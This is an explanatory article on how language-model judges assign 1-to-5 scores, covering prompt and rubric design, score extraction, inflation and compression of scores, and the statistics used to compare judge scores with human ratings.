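# Scores from 1 to 5 given by language-model judges: inflation, written justifications and agreement with human ratings

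## How a language model gives an answer a score from 1 to 5

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate a text, most often an answer from another language model. The judge receives the question, the answer and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. The verdict is often a whole number from 1 to 5, either for the answer as a whole or for each of several qualities, such as relevance and accuracy. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts a model towards outputs with high scores. Whether a judge's 4 means the same as a careful human reader's 4 depends a good deal on how the judge produces the number.

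*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the procedure as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt (instructions, perhaps a model answer) and ŷ is the verdict. A plain 1-to-5 judge cannot run a program or look up a source, so it has only its prompt and training to rely on. If an answer states a drug dosage, and the correct dosage is neither in C nor in what the model learned during training, the accuracy score is little better than a guess. The survey covers newer judges that call tools and gather evidence before they decide.

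### Why model judges displaced much human rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. For years the cheap alternative was a formula such as BLEU or ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text. Word overlap works tolerably well when there is roughly one right output, but it fails on open questions, where two good answers may share few phrases.

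In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using a model instead of human raters. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two human experts agreed in 81%. GPT-4 also scored answers individually from 1 to 10, and when the researchers converted those scores into winners, agreement with human experts was again 85%. But the conversion keeps only which answer scored higher, so the result doesn't show whether an 8 from GPT-4 meant the same as an 8 from a person.

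In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge against human ratings.

Language-model judges are attractive because they can score very large sets of responses. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a single model, GLM-5.2, scored 257,568 responses for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10 and wrote a short justification for each. At one minute per response, a person would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years, to do the same.

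### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Scoring an answer by itself is called pointwise scoring. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pointwise scoring takes far fewer model calls than pairwise comparison when there are many answers. Twenty answers to one question need 20 pointwise calls, but they form 190 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Pairwise comparison still takes many more calls when researchers compare only a selection of pairs. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), rating every exchange separately took 2,400 calls, while the pairwise version took 32,000. Some uses also require pointwise scoring. A teacher who marks one essay against a pass mark has no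 second essay to compare it with, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the applications that need an absolute judgement.

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each answer in a separate call, so a 3 in one call is comparable with a 3 in the next only if the judge applies the scale in the same way both times. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge sees both answers in one call, and nobody needs to define what a 3 is. For this reason, *From Weights to Words* (2026) treats pointwise scores as more prone to drift across a collection and keeps them mainly for quick tests during development.

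Pointwise scoring also produces many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, but declared a tie in 3.9% when it compared the two directly.

One prompt can combine the two methods. The relevance judge in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives each of two responses a score from 1 to 5 and then names a winner, which must have the higher score. These scores are not strictly pointwise, because the judge reads both responses before scoring either.

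### What the prompt contains

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide a rating prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the quality to rate with the standards for rating it, the text itself, and a closing line asking for the rating. A criterion is a quality to be rated. The rubric is the part of the instructions that names the criteria and explains what the scores mean, and an anchor is the description of a single score. The rationale is the judge's written justification. A short prompt with all of these might read as follows.

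```
Grade the answer below. Give it a whole-number score
from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria.

A language model can judge an answer by its relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question, and accuracy is whether its factual statements are true. Comprehensiveness is whether it covers what a full answer needs, and creativity is whether it offers ideas beyond the obvious ones.

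Scores for accuracy:
5 = every factual statement is true
4 = one small slip that would not mislead a reader
3 = the main claim is true, but a supporting detail is wrong
2 = the main claim is partly false
1 = the main claim is false or invented

Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}

For each criterion, write one or two sentences of
justification and then the score, in this form:
Accuracy rationale: ...
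Accuracy score: ...
```

Software replaces the words in braces with a real question and answer, and sends the prompt once for every answer. Only accuracy has anchors here, so the prompt leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 in creativity to the judge. Fuller rubrics define such differences. The one in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) gives relevance a 3 when an answer addresses part of the question but misses its core.

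Anchors also define what a criterion covers. The rubric for factual correctness in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) lowers the score for omissions as well as errors. A one-sentence answer that is true but leaves out half the relevant information would earn a 5 for accuracy under the example prompt and a lower score under that rubric. Two projects can therefore both report accuracy from 1 to 5 but measure different things.

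Relevance, accuracy and creativity also appeared in the earlier MT-Bench prompt for grading a single answer, which told the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The last of these and depth are close to comprehensiveness, which the prompt didn't name. The prompt asked for a short explanation and then one rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. It had no anchors, and the one rating covered all six factors. Zheng and colleagues called this a limitation and suggested that later work score the dimensions separately. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) still lists the same six factors in the same order in a judge prompt, but its judge writes a brief thought and then a yes or no instead of a score.

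### From the prompt to a number

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes in the whole text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose the judge has just written "Accuracy score:". The next token, the score token, carries the number. The model might assign a probability of 0.62 to "4", 0.21 to "3", 0.15 to "5" and 0.02 to "2", with almost nothing left for other tokens. A setting called temperature determines how the system chooses among them. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token, here "4". At higher temperatures, it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same answer can receive a 4 in one run and a 3 in the next. In both cases, the printed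 digit doesn't show how probable the other scores were, so some methods instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

An ordinary program then has to find the number in the judge's output. A rationale may contain other numbers ("two of the five claims are wrong"), so researchers ask for the score with a fixed label, in brackets or in JSON, a structured format that software reads easily. In one of the 2023 MT-Bench tests, where judges chose between two answers, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 returned badly formed verdicts in about 1% to 4% of cases, and GPT-4 in none. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made about 110,000 essay-scoring calls to 12 newer models and could read a score from every reply. A readable score may still not be one the scale allows. One exam in that study awards points in steps of 40, and a judge occasionally returned 100. Sunkavalli moved such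 values to the nearest permitted score, or to the lower one when the value fell exactly halfway, so 100 became 80. Another researcher might have discarded the reply or asked again, and such choices affect the results slightly.

The order of the output matters because the token in position k has probability P(tokenₖ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenₖ₋₁), which depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the rationale comes first, it can affect the score. For example, a sentence that points out a wrong date can make a "3" more probable. If the score comes first, the rationale may still be sensible, but it played no part in producing the score. Chiang and Lee observe that one could stop the model right after the number and get the same rating.

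Asking for an explanation can change the score even when the judge writes the score first, because the request is in the prompt, which comes before everything the judge writes. Many current models also write out reasoning before their visible reply, so the score follows other text even when it opens the reply.

The text that comes before a score can make it less accurate as well as more accurate. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 6 of 20 when it first had to solve the problem itself. In many of the remaining failures, its working repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without showing it the faulty answers, and pasted that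 solution into the judge's prompt. Failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and current models are far better at maths, but their scores still depend on the preceding text because this dependence is part of the method.

When a judge scores relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity in a single reply, earlier scores can affect later ones, because the model generates each score from text that includes the previous ones. Sunkavalli found that sub-scores from one call reflected a common impression of the essay, and that using a separate call for each criterion halved this effect.

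### Too high, too close together, or in the wrong order

Judge scores can differ from human scores in ways that are easy to confuse with one another. The table shows invented scores for four answers from a human rater and three judges.

| Answer | Human | Inflated judge | Compressed judge | Misordering judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
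| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The inflated judge scores every answer one point higher than people do. Its bias, the average of judge score minus human score over the same answers, is +1. A positive bias is called score inflation. A high average, such as 4.6, is not inflation if the human scores for those answers also average 4.6. The scores in this column put the answers in the same order as the human scores, and subtracting one point from each would correct them.

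The compressed judge has a bias of zero but uses only the scores 2 and 3. It gives A and B the same score, and does the same for C and D, so no calculation on those scores can separate the answers in either pair. The misordering judge also has a bias of zero, and its scores have the same four-point spread as the inflated judge's, but it scores A above B and C above D. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores would correct neither error.

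Real judges show these faults in different combinations. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for the Brazilian school-leaving exam. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000, or almost 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlations did not reflect this difference because correlation ignores how high or low a judge's scores are overall.

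Landesberg's GPT-5 judge clearly compressed its scores, using only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of the 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although the reference labels preferred one. When asked to compare those same pairs directly, GPT-5 chose an answer 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of the pairs. It could therefore detect much of the difference in quality that was missing from its scores. The judge also misordered some answers. Where its separate scores differed, they favored the same answer as the reference labels in 75.2% of cases and the other answer in the rest.

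Inflation can also cause compression. The scale stops at 5, so a judge that adds a point to every score gives a 5 both to answers that deserve a 4 and to answers that deserve a 5.

"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. A judge's rating scale is calibrated to the degree that its 4 means the same as a human rater's 4. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right. Landesberg measured the second kind for GPT-5's pairwise choices. When the prompt asked for the probability that one answer was better, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average. The probabilities of the output tokens differed by 0.27.

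Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. The 0.62 in the earlier example is the probability that the model writes "4" after that particular text, not the probability that a human rater would give the answer a 4. A judge can assign a probability of 0.99 to a score that every human rater would think too high.

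## Checking the scores against human ratings

Researchers check whether a judge's scores are inflated, compressed or misordered by having several people rate each answer in a sample, using the same rubric as the judge. They measure how closely the raters agree, then compare the judge's score for each answer with the average human rating. Disagreement among the raters limits what this comparison can show, because if two careful readers give the same answer a 2 and a 4, there is no single right score for the judge to match.

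### Collecting the human ratings

Raters should work separately and without seeing the judge's scores, because ratings tend to move together once people see each other's. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 in two rounds and saw each other's first-round scores before the second. Their agreement can be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Some of that rise may come from experts fixing their own mistakes and some from deferring to colleagues, and alpha can't separate the two.

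Training helps raters apply the rubric consistently. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators model examples and then a pilot of 350 tasks. They checked every pilot rating and required 80% accuracy before the main annotation began.

More raters give a steadier average. If the scores of two individual raters correlate at R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

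R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

If one rater's scores have a reliability (R₁) of 0.5, close to Narayanan's figure for a group of paid online raters, the average score has a reliability of 0.75 with three raters, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. The square root of the reliability is roughly the highest correlation any judge can reach with that average, which is 0.71 with one rater and 0.87 with three. A judge that correlates at 0.70 with one such rater's scores may therefore be about as good as the data can show. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated how developers pick the best of several judges. They found that going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice more than changing the agreement statistic did.

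Averaging also makes some comparisons between judges and people unfair. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), 15 people rated the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. The people's alpha with one another was 0.68, while the judges' alpha against the people's average was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on how detailed the prompt was. An average of 15 ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating, so the higher alpha does not make the judges better raters than people. A fairer test compares one person with the average of the others. On SummEval, one expert's coherence scores correlated at 0.72 with the other experts' average, while the largest judge in Narayanan's study reached 0.57 with the average of all three. On relevance, the expert and the judge both reached 0.59.

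The choice of raters also matters. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with nonexperts, only three for each task, on material that experts had already graded. On school essays, the judge's average error was smaller than the nonexperts' by 3 percentage points of the scale. On 48 answers about specialised biology, each graded by three doctoral-level biologists, its advantage was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If the researchers had checked the judge against the nonexperts' essay scores, they would have used a standard further from the experts' grades than the judge's own scores were. Experts also make mistakes, and Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong expert labels account for some of the error that remains in the best judges.

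### What each statistic measures

Suppose people and a judge give ten answers these scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The human average is 3.2 and the judge's is 4.1, so the bias is +0.9. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap regardless of sign, is also 0.9, because the judge never scores an answer lower than people do. The two numbers differ when a judge scores some answers too high and others too low. A judge that is one point too high on half the answers and one point too low on the rest has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 1. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a mild case of this with VADER, an older program that rates sentiment from a word list. Its bias was 0.05 points, against an average of 0.07 for the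 language-model judges, but its typical error on a single sentence was larger than theirs.

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's score equals the human score. Here it is three out of ten, or 30%. When several people rate each answer, their average is often not a whole number, so researchers have to round it or use the most common rating before counting matches.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It divides their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, by the product of their standard deviations, which measure their spread. In the example, that is 0.78 / (1.25 × 0.70), or 0.89. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied answers sharing an average rank, and also comes to 0.89. Adding a point to every judge score changes neither correlation. Compressing the scores evenly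 doesn't change Pearson correlation either, so a judge that gave 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 to answers humans scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have a perfect correlation of 1.

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their own mix of scores but matched only by chance. It is calculated by multiplying, for each possible score, the share of answers that got that score from people by the share that got it from the judge, then adding the results. Here Pₑ is 0.22, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.78, or 0.10.

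Plain kappa counts a 4 in place of a 5 as just as bad as a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more heavily, and the common quadratic version squares them. It compares the average squared gap in the data, 1.3, with the average after pairing every human score with every judge score, 2.86. The result is 1 − 1.3 / 2.86, or 0.55. The same number comes from a formula that makes the difference from Pearson correlation plain:

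κ_w = 2 × covariance / (human variance + judge variance + bias²)

Inflation lowers weighted kappa because the squared bias is in its denominator, but it does not affect Pearson correlation. A difference in spread between the judge's scores and the human ratings also lowers weighted kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha also has the form 1 − observed gap / expected gap, but it calculates the expected gap from all twenty scores pooled together, regardless of who gave them. With squared gaps, alpha here is 1 − 1.3 / 2.58, or 0.50. Alpha suits human panels because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The same ratings give different alphas when treated as unordered categories, ranks or numbers, so researchers need to state which version they report.

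The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into parts. In the example, differences between answers account for 0.87, the constant difference between judge and people for 0.38, and leftover disagreement for 0.27. The absolute-agreement version divides the first part by the sum of all three, which gives 0.57. The consistency version leaves the constant difference out of the sum, so it ignores inflation and gives 0.76. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.76 without naming the version, readers can't tell whether the judge is too generous.

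The table adds a useless judge that gives all ten answers a 3.

| Statistic | Inflated judge | Judge that always gives 3 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.9 | −0.2 | Errors that cancel out; wrong order |
| Mean absolute error | 0.9 | 1.0 | Direction of the errors; wrong order |
| Exact agreement | 30% | 30% | Size and direction of the errors |
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | Undefined | Inflation; even compression |
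| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | Undefined | Any error that keeps the order |
| Plain kappa | 0.10 | 0 | Size and direction of the errors |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.55 | 0 | Which fault lowered it |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.50 | 0.04 | Which fault lowered it |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.57 | 0 | Which fault lowered it |

The useless judge has less bias than the inflated one and matches the human ratings equally often. Its correlations are undefined because its scores are all the same, which puts a zero in the denominator. Weighted kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation show that it is useless, but each combines inflation, compression and misordering into one number. A developer can better diagnose a judge's faults by looking at the bias, a correlation and the two standard deviations together. For the inflated judge, the bias is +0.9, the correlation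 is 0.89, and the standard deviation is 0.70, compared with 1.25 for the human ratings. Its scores are too high and use too little of the scale, but they are roughly in the right order.

### Correlation first, then agreement

Han and colleagues at NVIDIA designed a two-step test that distinguishes correlation from agreement. Three trained annotators scored each of 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, covering areas including reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. They compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly addressed it, and 0 if it failed to address it or conflicted with the facts. The researchers then had 54 language models, from 2025 or earlier, judge the same answers.

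In the first step, a judge needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. Thirty-six judges passed. The second step takes the plain kappa between the judge and each annotator in turn and averages the three values. The annotators' own average kappa with each other was 0.801. Han and colleagues express a judge's distance from the human level as

z = (judge's kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

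A judge counts as human-like if z lies between −1 and 1, and as super-consistent if z is above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 of the 54 passed both steps. Nine others had a high enough correlation but too little agreement. GPT-4o was one of these, with a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

A judge could succeed with a kappa below the human baseline of 0.801. Only five of the 27 successful judges were above it, and the lowest had 0.753. The paper describes a human average that changes with the judge in the group, and the reported z-scores centre on a kappa of about 0.78. A judge with a kappa of 0.780, for instance, got a z of −0.04. The width of the band is also a choice. Narrowing it to half a standard deviation leaves 18 successful judges, and widening it to 1.96 standard deviations admits 33. The standard deviation is calculated from only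 three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators.

A super-consistent judge agrees with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than a single person or miss subtleties that divide people. A judge can show this pattern without missing such subtleties. If each annotator departs from the consensus on a tenth of the answers, independently of the others, a judge that always gives the consensus score matches each annotator 90% of the time, while two annotators match each other only a little over 81% of the time, though the consensus could still be wrong.

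The inflated judge from the ten-answer example would pass the first step with its correlation of 0.89 but fail the second with its plain kappa of 0.10. The baseline of 0.801 does not apply to a scale from 1 to 5. Han and colleagues' annotators had three options and a reference answer, and people choosing among five scores for an open-ended answer will probably agree less often. Each project has to measure its own human baseline. On a five-point scale, it makes sense to use weighted kappa for both the people and the judge, because it gives partial credit for near misses.

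### How many answers, and which ones

Ten answers are enough to show how the statistics work but far too few to check a judge. The gaps between judge and human scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.74, so a 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about 0.4 to 1.4. With the same spread, the margin would be about 0.15 points either way for 100 answers and about 0.07 for 400, since halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

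In the RAND results, too, the smaller sample gave the wider interval. On the 48 biology answers, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 0.120, as a fraction of the scale, with an interval from 0.086 to 0.163. On 235 essays, its error was 0.134, and the interval, from 0.117 to 0.150, was less than half as wide. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an error of 0.152 on the biology answers, with an interval from 0.102 to 0.205. The two models' intervals on the biology answers overlap so much that 48 answers give little basis for choosing between the models.

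These margins assume that the answers are independent. SummEval's 1,600 summaries come from only 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems, so an article that is hard for a judge to assess may affect its scores for all 16 summaries. Narayanan therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole articles together with their summaries. For the same reason, answers to 20 different questions are better evidence about a judge than 20 answers to the same question.

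In a large sample, even trivial differences between the judge's scores and human scores become statistically significant. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 240 combinations of model, prompt, scale and task, each on about 500 sentences. Two-thirds of the combinations gave scores that differed significantly from the human scores, but only 7% were off by more than 0.3 points on average on the scale from 1 to 7. The size of the bias, with its margin of error, is therefore more useful than a significance test.

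A sample also needs enough bad answers. In the ten-answer example, the bias is 0.25 on the four answers that people scored 4 or 5, and 1.67 on the three they scored 1 or 2. A developer who checked only the four good answers would miss most of the inflation. The correlation would also fall from 0.89 to 0.58, because those answers differ less in quality, so small disagreements affect it more.

Random sampling from a strong model may produce very few answers that deserve a 1 or a 2. Selecting answers that the judge scored low doesn't solve this, because a judge that inflates scores may have given the worst answers a 3 or a 4. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had another model, Grok 4.1, write sentences with varying degrees of toxicity or positive and negative feeling, then had people rate them. For answer quality, a developer could include answers from weaker models or answers with deliberate errors.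 Such a sample no longer has the mix of good and bad answers that the judge will meet in use, so the judge's overall bias on the sample may differ from its bias in use. Reporting the bias separately for low, middle and high human scores avoids this problem.

Grouping answers by human score can make an accurate judge look biased. Some answers land in the lowest group because a rater was unusually harsh, so a judge that scores them correctly appears too generous. Similarly, the judge appears too harsh on answers that an unusually generous rater placed in the highest group. Averaging several ratings per answer reduces this effect because individual errors partly cancel out. Dev and colleagues' biology scores, for instance, are averages over three experts.

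### When people disagree for good reasons

Averaging human ratings can hide real disagreement between raters. If two raters give a bold poem a 1 for creativity and two give it a 5, the average is 3. A judge that gives the poem a 3 has zero error against the average, even though its score is 2 points away from every rater's.

Groups of raters can also differ, which can be tested with SummEval because, unusually, its ratings from two groups are separate. Besides the three experts, five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) scored all 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. Depending on the criterion, its scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Whether a developer considered the judge promising or discarded it would have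 depended on which group's ratings they had.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not scoring at random. But the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. Across six sizes of the judge model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

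The two groups seem to have been rating different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on the article being summarised. Their ratings are therefore of little use for comparing summarisation systems, however well they agree. Raters who agree closely share a standard, but it may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Narayanan could not identify the cause of the split. It may reflect procedure as well as expertise, because only the experts had the second round. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges.

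Other disagreement arises because raters must pick one score even when they find two defensible, such as a 3 and a 4. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct. If people usually pick the 3 and the judge usually picks the 4, their exact agreement will be low even though both would accept either score. Raters who both give a 4 may also disagree about which other scores are acceptable, for example if one would have accepted a 2 and the other a 5.

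Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every score they find reasonable, which gives the share of raters who accept each score for an answer. For example, 60% might accept a 3, 90% a 4 and 20% a 5. The judge also marks all acceptable scores, repeatedly if necessary, and researchers average the squared differences between its shares and the raters'. A cheaper remedy is to add an option for ambiguous cases, such as "maybe" in a yes-or-no task. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option worked as well as three without it.

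They also tried the idea on an existing dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with five models as judges. Raters had given only one verdict per comment, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With the assumed share at 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the usual method of counting exact matches, but it agreed with people on whether to filter out a comment in 55% of cases, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. With the assumed share at zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better choice, so the size of the problem in this test depends on a share that nobody had measured.

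The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the standard method picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one picked using sets of acceptable ratings. An ordinary project with scores from 1 to 5 can at least keep every individual human rating. The developer can then check whether the judge's errors fall on answers that people agree on, where they are probably real errors, or on answers that people also disagree on.

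### How often researchers make the comparison

Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers, of which 679 used a language-model judge. Of those 679, 254 (37%) compared the judge with human ratings. Among papers from 2025 that used a judge, roughly one in three did so. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 8% of papers made this comparison, but that figure is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff misquote it as the share among studies that used one. A language model extracted these counts, and human readers checked 90 of the papers and agreed with it on 89% of them.

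Cost only partly explains why papers don't compare judge scores with human ratings. Of the 679 papers, 433 included both a judge and some human evaluation, but 179 of these reported no comparison between the two. In about three-quarters of those 179, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison was probably possible.

Checking a judge's scores for overall quality is also not enough to show how well it scores individual criteria. In a closer reading of 70 papers, Yang and colleagues found moderately high median correlations between judges and people for overall quality, but medians of about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. They advise researchers to have people rate a subset of answers separately for each criterion, and to rely mainly on human experts for any criterion where the judge's scores correlate poorly with human ratings.

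## How the scores are distributed and when they are inflated

A high average score is not evidence of inflation by itself. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to score 100 answers for fluency from 0 to 5. The model's average was 4.34, and human raters using the same rubric averaged 4.39, so the high score reflected the fluency of the answers. To show inflation, researchers need human ratings of the same answers, or answers whose quality they know in some other way.

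*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test of 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. On scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, the scores bunched near the top, the two kinds of response had similar averages, and many pairs tied. The paper calls the scores inflated, but the test doesn't establish this, because nobody had determined what score each response deserved. The labels showed only which response was preferred, and a rejected response can still be good.

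### Chief executives, job applicants and measured work

Managers who rate employees on a five-point scale seldom use the two lowest categories and put most people in the middle category or the one above it. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether a language model does the same. They had GPT-5-mini return only a number when rating chief executives, for whom no objective standard exists, then job applications written to a set level of quality, and finally workers whose output was on record.

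GPT-5-mini rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The prompt contained only the executive's name and company, so the rating depended on what the model had learned in training. With ordinary labels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", about 60% of the executives received a 3, "Meets Expectations", and hardly any received a 1 or a 2. This resembles how managers rate people, but it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since the labels don't specify what an executive must do to exceed expectations.

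A second prompt defined a 5 as the best 20% of S&P 500 chief executives, a 4 as the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20%, so each score should go to about 100 of the roughly 500 executives. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to one executive (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4% of them. The average score was 3.57, when it should have been 3. The ratings were inflated overall, but the study can't show which executives were rated too high.

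Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate executives in groups of three or five, because people's ratings vary more when they compare several employees at once. The model's ratings varied more too, but the average went up. Even in groups of five with the 20% definitions, only 0.8% of executives received a 1.

GPT-5-mini wrote 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a randomly chosen level from the bottom 20% to the top 20%. A separate instance of the model rated them without seeing the level. When it rated one application at a time with ordinary labels, it gave most applications from the lowest level a 2 or a 3, and its ratings for the next level clustered around 3 and 4. Its ratings of the best applications were closer to their intended level.

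The table gives the average rating for executives and the expected rating for a middle-quality application, which comes from Rilke and Sliwka's regressions. Under the 20% definitions, both should be 3.

| | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, ordinary labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Executives, 20% definitions | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications, ordinary labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
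| Applications, 20% definitions | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Group rating reduced inflation for the applications but not for the executives. With groups of five and the 20% definitions, each score went to about 20% of the applications, as it should. Group rating also improved accuracy with ordinary labels, reducing the average gap between the rating and the intended level from 0.75 points to 0.51 in groups of five. The 20% definitions made the ratings more varied but had almost no effect on this gap, so more varied ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

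The intended level is only an instruction to GPT-5-mini, which wrote the applications. One application from the "bottom 20%" is a single rambling sentence, but it mentions group projects, Excel, basic statistics and some practice at presentations. A recruiter might have seen much worse applications. No people rated these ones, so the scores may look inflated partly because GPT-5-mini didn't write badly enough.

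The third test avoids this problem. In an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, online workers typed text from hard-to-read images, ten images on each of ten pages. The prompt gave GPT-5-mini a worker's result on one page, together with the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and the standard deviation (15.5 points). With the 20% definitions, the inflation and the crowding in the middle disappeared, even though the model rated one worker at a time. With ordinary labels, inflation was much weaker than before, but 56.5% of the ratings were still a 3. That may not be a mistake, because the prompt didn't specify how far from average a worker had to be for a 2 or a 4.

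Rilke and Sliwka then had GPT-5-mini estimate each worker's percentage of correct images, as human supervisors had done in the original experiment. Supervisors who knew that a higher rating meant a larger bonus for the worker gave ratings 9.7 points higher for the same page result. The same information changed GPT-5-mini's ratings by less than 0.1 points. The model's error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

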